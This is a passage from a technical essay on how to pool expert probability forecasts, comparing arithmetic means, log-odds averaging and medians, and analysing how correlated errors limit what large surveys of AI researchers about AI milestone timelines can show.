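Each rule guarantees a larger minimum improvement than the other under its own loss, so the argument from squared error is mainly useful to readers who have already chosen squared error as their loss.

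The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the experts' probabilities directly. Suppose one expert has taken all the available evidence into account, the others have nothing to add, and the forecaster can't tell which expert this is. Each of the $n$ experts then has a $1/n$ chance of being the right one to follow, so the laws of probability give the arithmetic mean as the forecast.

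Arithmetic means of probabilities also stay consistent across related questions. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, every event should get a third. The arithmetic mean gives this result, but the geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives each event 25%, for a total of 75%.

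A forecaster can rescale the three figures to add up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of the first event depends on which events the organisers ask about. With the same expert views, it is 32.5% if they ask only about that event and 33.3% if they ask about all three. The same problem arises with dates. Under the geometric mean of odds, the probability that a milestone arrives in the 2030s depends on whether the forecaster pools the cumulative probabilities for the start and end of the decade and then subtracts, or pools each respondent's probability for the decade.

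Averaging probabilities can also be the safer choice when underestimating a risk would do much more harm than overestimating it. If one engineer says a building has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and an equally trusted colleague says one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is high enough to justify keeping people out while either engineer might be right.

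### The case for averaging log-odds

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which taking the arithmetic mean loses information the experts have. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. Another does the same with the second bed. Together, they have nearly established that the monster is under the third bed, yet the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling, rescaled to add up to 100%, gives it 94.6%.

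Log-odds are a natural scale for combining evidence because Bayes' rule becomes addition on that scale. New evidence changes a person's log-odds by a fixed amount, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Neyman explains that averaging the log-odds of experts who started from the same probability therefore gives the view of an imaginary expert who received evidence of average strength. If the experts have different pieces of evidence, adding that evidence may be better than averaging it, which is the reason for extremizing.

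It also follows that a forecaster can pool and update in either order. If all respondents have log-odds $\ell_i$ and accept that a new piece of evidence is worth $\lambda$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i+\lambda)=\lambda+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i.$$

Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds gives the same result whether respondents update on new evidence before or after pooling. For example, suppose the respondents who said 1% and 10% see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Pooling first gives 3.2%, which the evidence raises to 25%. Updating first gives 9.2% and 52.6%, which also pool to 25%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling first gives 36.8% and updating first gives 30.9%.

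This argument depends on keeping the weights equal. The respondent who said 10% gave the evidence a higher probability than the other respondent did, by a ratio of 1.9 to 1.09, so seeing the evidence is a reason to give that respondent more weight. If the forecaster raises that weight from 50% to 64%, updating before averaging also gives 36.8%. Averaging probabilities is therefore also consistent, provided the forecaster reweights the respondents according to how well each predicted the evidence.

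A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* compared averaging probabilities with averaging log-odds in a simulation. Experts watched the same stream of news, but each stopped at a random moment and reported a well-calibrated probability. The forecaster didn't know who had watched longest. More extreme answers tended to come from experts who had seen more, and averaging log-odds did better across a wide range of settings. The essay's author accepted this as a fair case for averaging log-odds. The case wouldn't hold for a survey in which the most extreme answers come from people who spent the least time on the question.

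### What the median protects against

Another commenter describes ten people estimating the chance that a randomly filled-in lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. The median is one in 100 million, and would be even if four of the ten gave absurd answers.

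But the person who disagrees may be the only one who knows the relevant facts. In a reply to the lottery example, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. These are the same numbers as in the lottery example, so any formula that uses only the numbers will give the same forecast in both cases.

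The median can also be unstable when respondents split into two camps. If 51 of 101 respondents say 2% and the other 50 say 90%, the median is 2%, but it jumps to 90% if one person changes sides. The arithmetic mean moves by less than one percentage point. A trimmed mean is a compromise, but the forecaster has to decide what share of the highest and lowest answers to drop. Fixing that share in advance keeps the forecaster from choosing it to get a preferred result.

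### Results on settled questions

Neyman cites a 2014 comparison by Satopää and colleagues in which logarithmic pooling typically beat averaging, using about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. Later evidence from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is similar. On 847 settled yes-or-no questions, with all forecasters weighted equally, the geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score at 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean.

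These gaps are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered each rule's Brier score by at least 0.013, which is more than the gap between the best rule and the worst. The geometric mean of odds may also have done better partly because it usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean. If a community is too cautious, any rule that produces bolder forecasts will score better. When a forum user moved both pooled forecasts further from 50%, by the amount that worked best for each, their Brier scores were identical, and the geometric mean of odds kept its lead only on log loss.

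The Metaculus data contained only probabilities from 1% to 99%, where the pooling rules differ least. Hobbyists who forecast there can also see the community's forecast and revise their own, whereas researchers fill in ESPAI once and may answer 0%. The evidence favours the geometric mean of odds for a modest number of careful forecasters who give no zeros, but it is a much weaker guide to which rule to use for a large survey of researchers.

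### Pooling whole curves

For a milestone, each respondent $i$ has a cumulative curve $F_i(t)$. The forecaster can fix a year and pool the probabilities, or fix a probability and pool the years. With arithmetic means, the two methods are

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar Q(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(p),$$

where $Q_i(p)$ is the year in which respondent $i$'s curve reaches the probability $p$. On a graph with years along the bottom, pooling probabilities means averaging vertically and pooling years means averaging horizontally.

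They can give very different forecasts. Suppose one respondent expects a milestone soon and another expects it much later.

| Probability | First respondent's year | Second respondent's year | Average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2064 | 2047 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2075 | 2055 |
| 90% | 2040 | 2086 | 2063 |

Averaging the years gives an 80% chance that the milestone arrives between 2047 and 2063, although each of the two respondents puts that chance below 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives a cumulative probability that climbs to about 50% by the early 2040s, stays almost flat for two decades, and then climbs again. Averaging the probabilities is right if only one of the respondents understands the technology. Averaging the years makes more sense if both are making noisy estimates of the same date and their errors partly cancel.

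*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares the two methods in general. A quantile is the value at which a forecast's curve reaches a given probability. Both methods give a pooled forecast with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. Averaging quantiles also did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether averaging probabilities gave overconfident or underconfident forecasts.

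Answers about AI can run to thousands of years or more, whereas forecasts of inflation don't run to thousands of percent. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was about 1,310. For a 90% chance of HLMI, the median was 50 years and the mean about 457,000. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000.

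A few respondents can cause this, because a date can't be earlier than today but has no upper limit. If 900 people say 20 years and one says a million, the mean is 1,130 years. Someone who thinks the event may never happen has no 90% year, and counting that year as infinite makes the mean infinite. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one person in 901 can move the mean probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

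In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of years, but it had numerical and conceptual problems. The median was the only way of pooling years that he could get to work.

### Why the median gives the same curve both ways

With medians, the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two directions. Adamczewski noticed that both gave the same answer and suspected that a theorem explained it. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves that they are equivalent under certain conditions. The proof is short for an odd number of continuous, strictly increasing curves.

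Let there be $2m+1$ curves, and choose any year $t$ and probability $p$.

1. A curve has reached at least $p$ by year $t$ exactly when the year in which it reaches $p$ is no later than $t$. In symbols, $F_i(t)\ge p$ exactly when $Q_i(p)\le t$.
2. The median of the probabilities at year $t$ is at least $p$ exactly when at least $m+1$ of the curves satisfy $F_i(t)\ge p$.
3. By the first step, that happens exactly when at least $m+1$ of the curves satisfy $Q_i(p)\le t$.
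4. This in turn happens exactly when the median of the years is no later than $t$.

So the curve pooled by probabilities has reached $p$ by year $t$ if and only if the curve pooled by years has. This is true for every $p$ and $t$, so the curves are identical.

With an even number of respondents, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, and the midpoint of two probabilities may not match the midpoint of two years. In a large survey, the two middle values are usually close together, so the difference is small.

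The median curve doesn't represent a single "median expert", because one respondent may be in the middle for 2040 and another for 2080. It also tends to be steeper than the mean curve, because outlying answers move the mean more than the median. If three respondents give 2%, 10% and 60% for an early year, the median is 10% and the mean is 24%. If they give 40%, 95% and 99% for a late year, the median is 95% and the mean is 78%. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the occupations he plotted.

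A steeper curve isn't necessarily overconfident. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, because averaging their probabilities spreads the forecast out too much. But survey respondents are probably neither independent nor well calibrated, so the result gives only limited support for using the median on ESPAI.

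### The 2023 ESPAI curves, reanalysed

Grace and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the respondents' probabilities at each year. Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median and gives equal weight to the HLMI and FAOL questions. The table gives the years in which each pooled curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Question | Pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
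| FAOL | Arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 comes from AI Impacts, whereas Grace and colleagues report 2116 for the same 50% point.

The last row changes both the rule and the question, so the table can't show the effect of the median alone. That row also uses curves that fit each respondent's answers exactly, but this hardly affects the pooled result. Adamczewski also pooled the two questions separately by the median, and says the 50% years were very close to the published ones. The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes mainly from adding the FAOL answers, and its validity depends on whether the two questions should be treated as one.

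The choice of rule matters more at the two ends. By the mean, FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. In 2500, most respondents' curves make it nearly certain, but a substantial minority are still far lower, which holds the mean down. The median doesn't depend on how low that minority goes. This helps explain why the combined curve takes only 55 years to get from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL by the mean, even though the researchers are no more certain in the last row than in the others.

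The FAOL answers are also hard to pool under any rule. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves are very low and a few are high. For 2080 and 2100, they form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean then falls between the clusters, where there are few respondents, and the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger.

For 2050, the HLMI row gives a probability of just over 50%, and each of the other two gives about 20%. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of switching to the median as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median because it gives the same curve in both directions, which is convenient but doesn't make it more accurate. It would be sensible to publish the mean and median curves for the same question side by side, and to treat dates on which they differ by decades as unsettled.

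Readers who compare surveys also need to know how each one pools its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports each group's median forecast for AGI, while ESPAI's 2047 figure comes from a mean of probabilities. This difference in method may explain some of any gap between such figures, though its effect is probably small at the 50% point.

### Zeros and capped answers

The table omits the geometric mean of odds because the method doesn't work with ESPAI's answers of exactly 0% and 100%. A single answer of 0% or 100% makes the pooled forecast the same extreme value, and if both are present, the result is undefined because the calculation multiplies zero by infinity. Adamczewski found that for almost any year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

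Capping, which statisticians call winsorizing, limits the effect of extreme answers. The forecaster picks a limit, such as 1%, then raises every answer below 1% to 1% and lowers every answer above 99% to 99%. Unlike a trimmed mean, this keeps every respondent in the pool, but it makes the most extreme answers less extreme.

The result then depends on the limit. Suppose the five respondents from the first example answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

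| Answers capped at | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 15.8% |
| 1% and 99% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 2.4% |
| No cap | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of the uncapped answers is 15.2%, close to the first row. Adamczewski saw something similar in the real data, where the arithmetic mean for both HLMI and FAOL looked roughly like the geometric mean of odds with answers capped at about 10% and 90%. He considers this capping extreme, since half of the respondents had to say when the probability would reach exactly 10% and 90%. It would be odd to ask about those probabilities and then distrust anything beyond them.

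That criticism is fair if researchers' small probabilities are taken at face value. But if many of the zeros come from rounding or haste, treating 0.01% much like 5% may do less harm than letting a careless zero determine the forecast. For ESPAI, the capped versions are mainly useful for checking how much the forecast depends on the most extreme answers.

### Three kinds of interval

A pooled forecast often comes with a shaded band or a range, which can mean any of three things.

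A **confidence interval** for the pooled figure measures how much it might have differed if the organisers had happened to get other respondents from the same population. For an arithmetic mean of independent answers with standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\bar p\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If 1,000 people give answers with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 14.6% to 17.4%. Four times as many respondents would halve its width. Grace and colleagues' bands are intervals of this kind, but they compute them by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and pools the answers in each sample.

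The **spread of opinion** measures how much respondents disagree, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves. For the combined question, the pooled probability by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. For 2103, the pooled probability is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He tried shading the middle 95%, but that covered almost the whole graph. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording rather than disagreement between people.

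Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules that keep people's disagreement in the forecast. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's opinion can be the whole range from 20% to 40%. This works for a small panel whose members roughly agree. With all of ESPAI's respondents, the range would cover nearly everything from 0% to 100% for most years.

The pooled probability or curve itself represents the **uncertainty about the event**. The combined ESPAI curve gives a 60% chance that full automation becomes feasible between 2048 and 2103, a 20% chance that it happens earlier, and a 20% chance that it happens later or never. If every AI researcher had been surveyed and had given this same curve, the confidence interval and the spread of opinion would both have shrunk to nothing, but the date would be just as uncertain.

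## How correlated errors limit what a large survey can show

The usual confidence interval for a pooled figure assumes that respondents' errors are independent. If the errors are positively correlated, a large survey is less precise than its sample size suggests, by an amount that depends on the strength of the correlation.

### The effective number of respondents

Let a respondent's error be the gap between their answer and the one that a careful judge with all the available evidence would give. Suppose that, over many questions, the errors average zero, each respondent's errors have variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two respondents have correlation $r$. The covariance of each pair is then $rs^2$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors is the total of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, and turning the sum into an average divides that variance by $n^2$:

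$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent respondents would have variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of respondents:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is zero, every respondent counts in full. If $r$ is above zero, $m$ can never exceed $1/r$, however many people answer.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 1,714 people answered on HLMI. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about as much as five independent respondents:

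$$\frac{1714}{1+1713\times 0.2}\approx 5.$$

The 0.2 is an assumption, since the survey doesn't provide a value for $r$. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 1,714 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,714 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
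| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice between two people, reduces 1,714 respondents to 95.

Suppose each answer's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 20. The variances are 100 and 400, so the shared part makes up a fifth of the total and $r$ is 0.2. Averaging 1,714 answers cuts the individual variance from 400 to 0.2 but leaves the shared variance at 100. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the spread of the answers would extend about 1 point either side of the mean, but the mean's error has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the interval should extend about 20 points either side.

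Real respondents are not all equally correlated. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the formula still gives the expected squared error for a randomly chosen group when variances and correlations differ. In that case, $s^2$ is the average variance, and $r$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents repeat one figure from a well-known article, while the other 600 answer independently. In about 16% of pairs, both respondents copied the figure, so the average correlation is 0.16. The effective number of respondents is therefore about 6, even though 600 answered independently.

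### How correlated forecasters are in practice

Diebold and colleagues measured these correlations in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 economists now take part each quarter. They compared forecasts made between 1968 and 2023 with what happened. The correlation between the economists' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. At those values, an unlimited number of economists would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth, and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation.

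Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few forecasters. For inflation one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters lowered the expected squared error by 34% compared with a single forecaster, and averaging fifteen lowered it by 39%. Organisers may still want more than five, because a larger panel protects against drawing a bad group. The figure for five is an average over all the groups of five that might have been drawn, and Diebold and colleagues point out that the best and worst groups perform very differently.

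Errors in AI surveys could be less correlated than economists' errors, which come partly from events that nobody could have foreseen. An unexpected recession makes every growth forecast too high, even if each economist weighed the evidence perfectly. Soule (2019) notes in the dissertation *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations* that such events can make experts look correlated. In a probability forecast, a good respondent allows for unforeseeable events by not answering 0% or 100%, so the correlation that matters is between respondents' errors of judgement. The economists' figures show that high correlations are possible, but they shouldn't be used as estimates for AI researchers.

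### The best weights and why some are negative

If all respondents are equally accurate and equally correlated, the best weighted average gives them equal weights. If they differ, other weights can do better. Soule traces the general formula to Bates and Granger in 1969 and Winkler in 1981. It uses a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table that has each respondent's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For forecasts without a consistent bias, the weights that add up to 1 and minimise the expected squared error are

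$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The variance of the pooled error is $1/(\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$.

Suppose two experts estimate how many years away a milestone is. Their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 years and a correlation of 0.8, so the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. With only two experts, the formula reduces to

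$$w_1=\frac{4-1.6}{1+4-2\times1.6}\approx 1.33,\qquad w_2=\frac{1-1.6}{1+4-2\times1.6}\approx -0.33.$$

If the first expert says 20 years and the second says 23, the pooled forecast is 19, which is lower than both answers. This happens because the two experts tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the second is usually further off. When the first is one year too high, the second is 1.6 years too high on average. A higher answer from the second expert therefore suggests that both are too high. The best correction is to subtract a third of the gap between the two answers from the first expert's answer.

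The second expert therefore helps estimate the first expert's error. The pooled error has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the first expert alone and 2.05 for the simple average. With these standard deviations, the second expert's weight is negative whenever the correlation is above 0.5, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) used the same approach to work out how much each additional correlated expert contributes. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) summarises the surprising answer as "usually very little" and explains it geometrically using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

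Two respondents' errors can be plotted on a graph, with one respondent's error on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the errors are independent and equally large, the possible pairs form a round cloud. If they are positively correlated, the cloud stretches along the diagonal where both respondents make the same error. If the true answer were one unit higher and the errors stayed the same, both answers would rise by one unit, which is a move along the same diagonal. A change in the truth and a shared error therefore have the same effect on the answers, and a longer cloud makes them harder to tell apart.

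The effective number of respondents measures this difficulty. A one-unit change in the truth moves the pair of answers by $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41 units. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the cloud's standard deviation along the diagonal is also 1, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2, which is also the effective number of respondents. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation along the diagonal rises to 1.34, and both the squared distance and the effective number of respondents fall to 1.11.

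Morrison and Schmittlein also show that the formula gives strange results when errors are almost perfectly correlated. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 years, a correlation of exactly 1 gives weights of 2 and −1 and an error variance of zero. The second expert's error would always be twice the first's, so the weights would cancel the errors and produce a perfect forecast from two imperfect experts. No forecaster could know a correlation precisely enough to rely on this.

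### Why agreement doesn't reveal shared error

A survey on an unsettled question shows how much respondents disagree, but not how far they all are from the truth. If a shared error raises every answer by 10 points, the gaps between respondents stay the same. When each respondent's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the expected variance between respondents is $s^2(1-r)$, which is the variance of only the part of the error they don't share.

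Suppose the answers of 1,714 respondents have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each row of this table is equally consistent with those answers.

| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation of the shared error | Effective number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1,714 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 points | 20 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 2 |
| 0.8 | 40 points | 1.25 |

Close agreement can come from good evidence or from a shared mistake. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) analyses the answers of 85 students in Germany who gave the probability that each of 180 general-knowledge statements was true. Almost all of them were confident that London is the capital of England. Most were also confident that English was the official language of the United States, which was false when they answered. Someone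 who saw only the students' probabilities could not tell which confident majority was right.

A forecaster therefore needs settled questions to estimate $r$, or else must assume a value. The shorter-range questions in LEAP will provide some, but researchers' errors about next year may be more or less correlated than their errors about 2050. The questions can also be correlated with each other. If fifty of them depend on whether AI progress speeds up, one surprise could make most respondents wrong on all fifty, and the forecaster would learn little more than from a single question.

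The 69-year gap between ESPAI's 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL shows some shared error before either question settles. If the two events are the same, at least one of the dates must be wrong by more than 34 years. This is a minimum, because any further error that both groups share would shift both dates equally and leave the gap unchanged.

Forecasters who have to choose $r$ by judgement could ask several people and average their answers. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging several experts' assessments of a correlation improved accuracy, though each extra expert helped less. The people judging $r$ may share errors too, so showing the result for several values of $r$ is still sensible.

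### Where shared errors in AI surveys might come from

Many respondents rely on the same papers and news. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an earlier observation that most experts have access to much the same information. This is probably true of ESPAI respondents, who publish at the same venues. Their 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Unrelated changes of mind would probably not have moved the average so far, so many respondents were probably reacting to the same developments. This is evidence of shared information but not necessarily of shared error, since the developments may have been good reasons to expect HLMI sooner.

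Respondents may also extrapolate the same trend. If AI progress then slows or speeds up, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The evidence for this comes from economics, where Diebold and colleagues found that forecasters' errors are more highly correlated for growth than for inflation. This fits their explanation that simple extrapolation is hard to beat for short-term growth, whereas inflation calls for a wider range of models. There is no comparable measurement for AI surveys, but averaging forecasts based on the same graph probably improves accuracy less than averaging forecasts made with different methods.

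A third possible source of correlated error is common training, which Broomell and Budescu also discuss. It may help explain why the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed eightfold in their odds of human extinction from AI. The two groups can't both be right, so the members of at least one probably share an error. But the groups differ in more than training, and people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to become AI experts or to take part.

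Finally, ESPAI respondents answer separately, unlike Metaculus users and XPT participants, but some may repeat a widely reported estimate they remember, perhaps one from an earlier ESPAI. Their answers don't show how many do this, but the example with 400 copied answers shows why it would matter.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

With a long record of past errors, a forecaster could estimate the whole covariance matrix. For $k$ experts, the matrix contains $(k^2+k)/2$ separate numbers, which is 55 for ten experts and almost 1.5 million for the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI. Most forecasters have records of far fewer past errors than that, so the weights they calculate partly reflect chance.

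Even accuracy alone is difficult to judge. If two equally skilled experts have independent, normally distributed errors on ten past questions, one will have at least twice the average squared error of the other about 29% of the time. A forecaster who gives the apparently better expert twice the weight will make the pool less accurate on future questions. Soule notes that the simple average often beats theoretically better weights in practice, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights outweigh the benefit of using them. Past accuracy can also be a poor guide when experts change their methods or when the conditions they are forecasting change.

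Soule estimates each expert's error variance but uses one common correlation for every pair. For ten experts, this reduces the number of parameters from 55 to 11. In his simulations, assuming a correlation of 0.3 beat the simple average more often than the alternatives he tried did. The table shows why a moderate assumption can be safer, giving the variance of the pooled error for the two experts with standard deviations of 1 and 2 years.

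| True correlation | Equal weights | Weights assuming 0.8 | Weights assuming 0.3 | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.22 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

Weights based on a correlation of 0.8 are the best possible if the true correlation is 0.8, but worse than equal weights if the errors are independent. Weights based on 0.3 do fairly well in every row of the table. Equal weights do badly in most rows because the example assumes that the forecaster knows how accurate each expert is, which is rarely true.

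*Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* suggests a simpler rule of thumb. For independent errors, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each error variance. Because most errors are not independent, its author tends to use less extreme weights, closer to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For the two experts, those weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the combined error variance is 0.89 if the errors are independent and 1.60 if their correlation is 0.8. The author isn't confident in the rule, since correlated errors can justify giving the more accurate expert even more weight, as they do in this example.

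Soule tested the common-correlation method on 74 series of economic forecasts, covering seven indicators and 15 countries, and on 23 sets of estimates from experiments. It beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin, and in many cases it also beat the average of the five experts with the best records. He also proposed using estimated weights only when the experts' records differ by more than chance would readily explain, and otherwise using a simple average. In simulations, this made the combined estimate less likely to do worse than the simple average, with little loss of accuracy.

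Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick (2024) developed the method further in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*. They derived the best form for the common correlation and gave Bayesian ways to estimate it that combine the available data with an initial assumption. Their method outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with short track records.

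ESPAI's HLMI answers don't have even a short track record, because none of the respondents' HLMI forecasts has been resolved. If a forecaster has no reason to think that some respondents are more accurate or more independent than others, equal weights are the natural choice. Diebold and colleagues show that equal weights are optimal when all the variances and correlations are equal, even if the correlations are high. With high correlations, though, the average could still be imprecise.

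### Learning from settled questions

Bayesian models can also account for correlation between respondents. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) designed a model for cases with little past data. It includes each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, as well as the dependence between experts. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) models the correlation directly, for both human experts and computer classifiers. In *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) use a model of correlated experts to estimate how much asking another expert would help.

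The 2026 model by Trick and colleagues explains correlation through the questions. Some questions are easy for almost everyone, and others mislead almost everyone. The model gives forecaster $k$ two skill numbers, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, and question $n$ two difficulty numbers, $\gamma_n$ and $\delta_n$. It then treats the forecaster's probability $x$ as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

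$$x\sim\begin{cases}\text{Beta}(\alpha_k+\gamma_n,\ \beta_k+\delta_n) & \text{if the statement is false,}\\ \text{Beta}(\beta_k+\delta_n,\ \alpha_k+\gamma_n) & \text{if it is true.}\end{cases}$$

The mean of a beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both. Suppose a forecaster has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, so their average answer to a true statement would be 75% if the question had no effect. On an easy question with $\gamma=0$ and $\delta=10$, the average rises to 13/14, or 93%. On a misleading question with $\gamma=10$ and $\delta=0$, it falls to 3/14, or 21%. The same $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are added for every forecaster who answers a question, so their answers move together. The larger $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are compared with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the higher the correlation.

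A computer estimates the skill numbers from settled questions. When everyone is confident about a new question, the statement may be true and easy, or false and misleading. The calculation has to include both possibilities, which keeps the pooled forecast from becoming too certain.

Trick and colleagues tested the model on the 180 general-knowledge statements. They predicted whether each statement was true after fitting the model using the correct answers to the other 179. The average correlation between two students was 0.29 on false statements and 0.33 on true ones. The model's Brier score was 0.118. The next best method, from Turner and colleagues, corrects each person's calibration before averaging log-odds, and it scored 0.125. The best of Trick and colleagues' earlier models, which treated the students as independent, scored 0.141.

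The models that assumed independence almost always gave forecasts close to 0% or 100%, because they counted a widespread misconception as if each student had reached it separately. Forecasts from Trick and colleagues' model were less extreme than these, but more extreme than those from Turner and colleagues' models. The model's advantage over the next best method is small and comes from a single set of general-knowledge statements, so the results support the claim that ignoring correlation causes overconfidence more strongly than the claim that this model is the best solution.

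The model would be difficult to apply to AI surveys because it can't represent subgroups, such as language-model researchers and roboticists, that have their own shared errors. It also needs enough settled questions to estimate how often a confident majority is wrong. In the students' data, the model estimated that about 14% of the statements were misleading. There is little reason to expect the same percentage for AI milestones.

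## Correcting for evidence that respondents share

When two forecasters agree, the right pooled forecast depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, so the chance that it is two-headed starts at 1/2. Two forecasters then each see a flip of that coin come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that it was drawn rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and each forecaster puts the probability at 2/3.

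If they watched the same flip, they know no more together than either knows alone, and the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they watched separate flips, the coin has come up heads twice. Each result doubles the odds, which makes them 4 to 1, so the pooled forecast should be 4/5. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3 in both cases. No formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both cases, because the forecasts are identical.

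Extremizing is a correction for separate evidence. The usual formula takes a pooled probability $p$ and raises its odds to a power $a$:

$$\hat p=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}.$$

With $a=1$ the forecast stays the same, and a larger $a$ moves it further from 1/2. With $a=2$, a forecast of 2/3 becomes (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5, which is correct if the respondents saw separate flips but not if they shared one.

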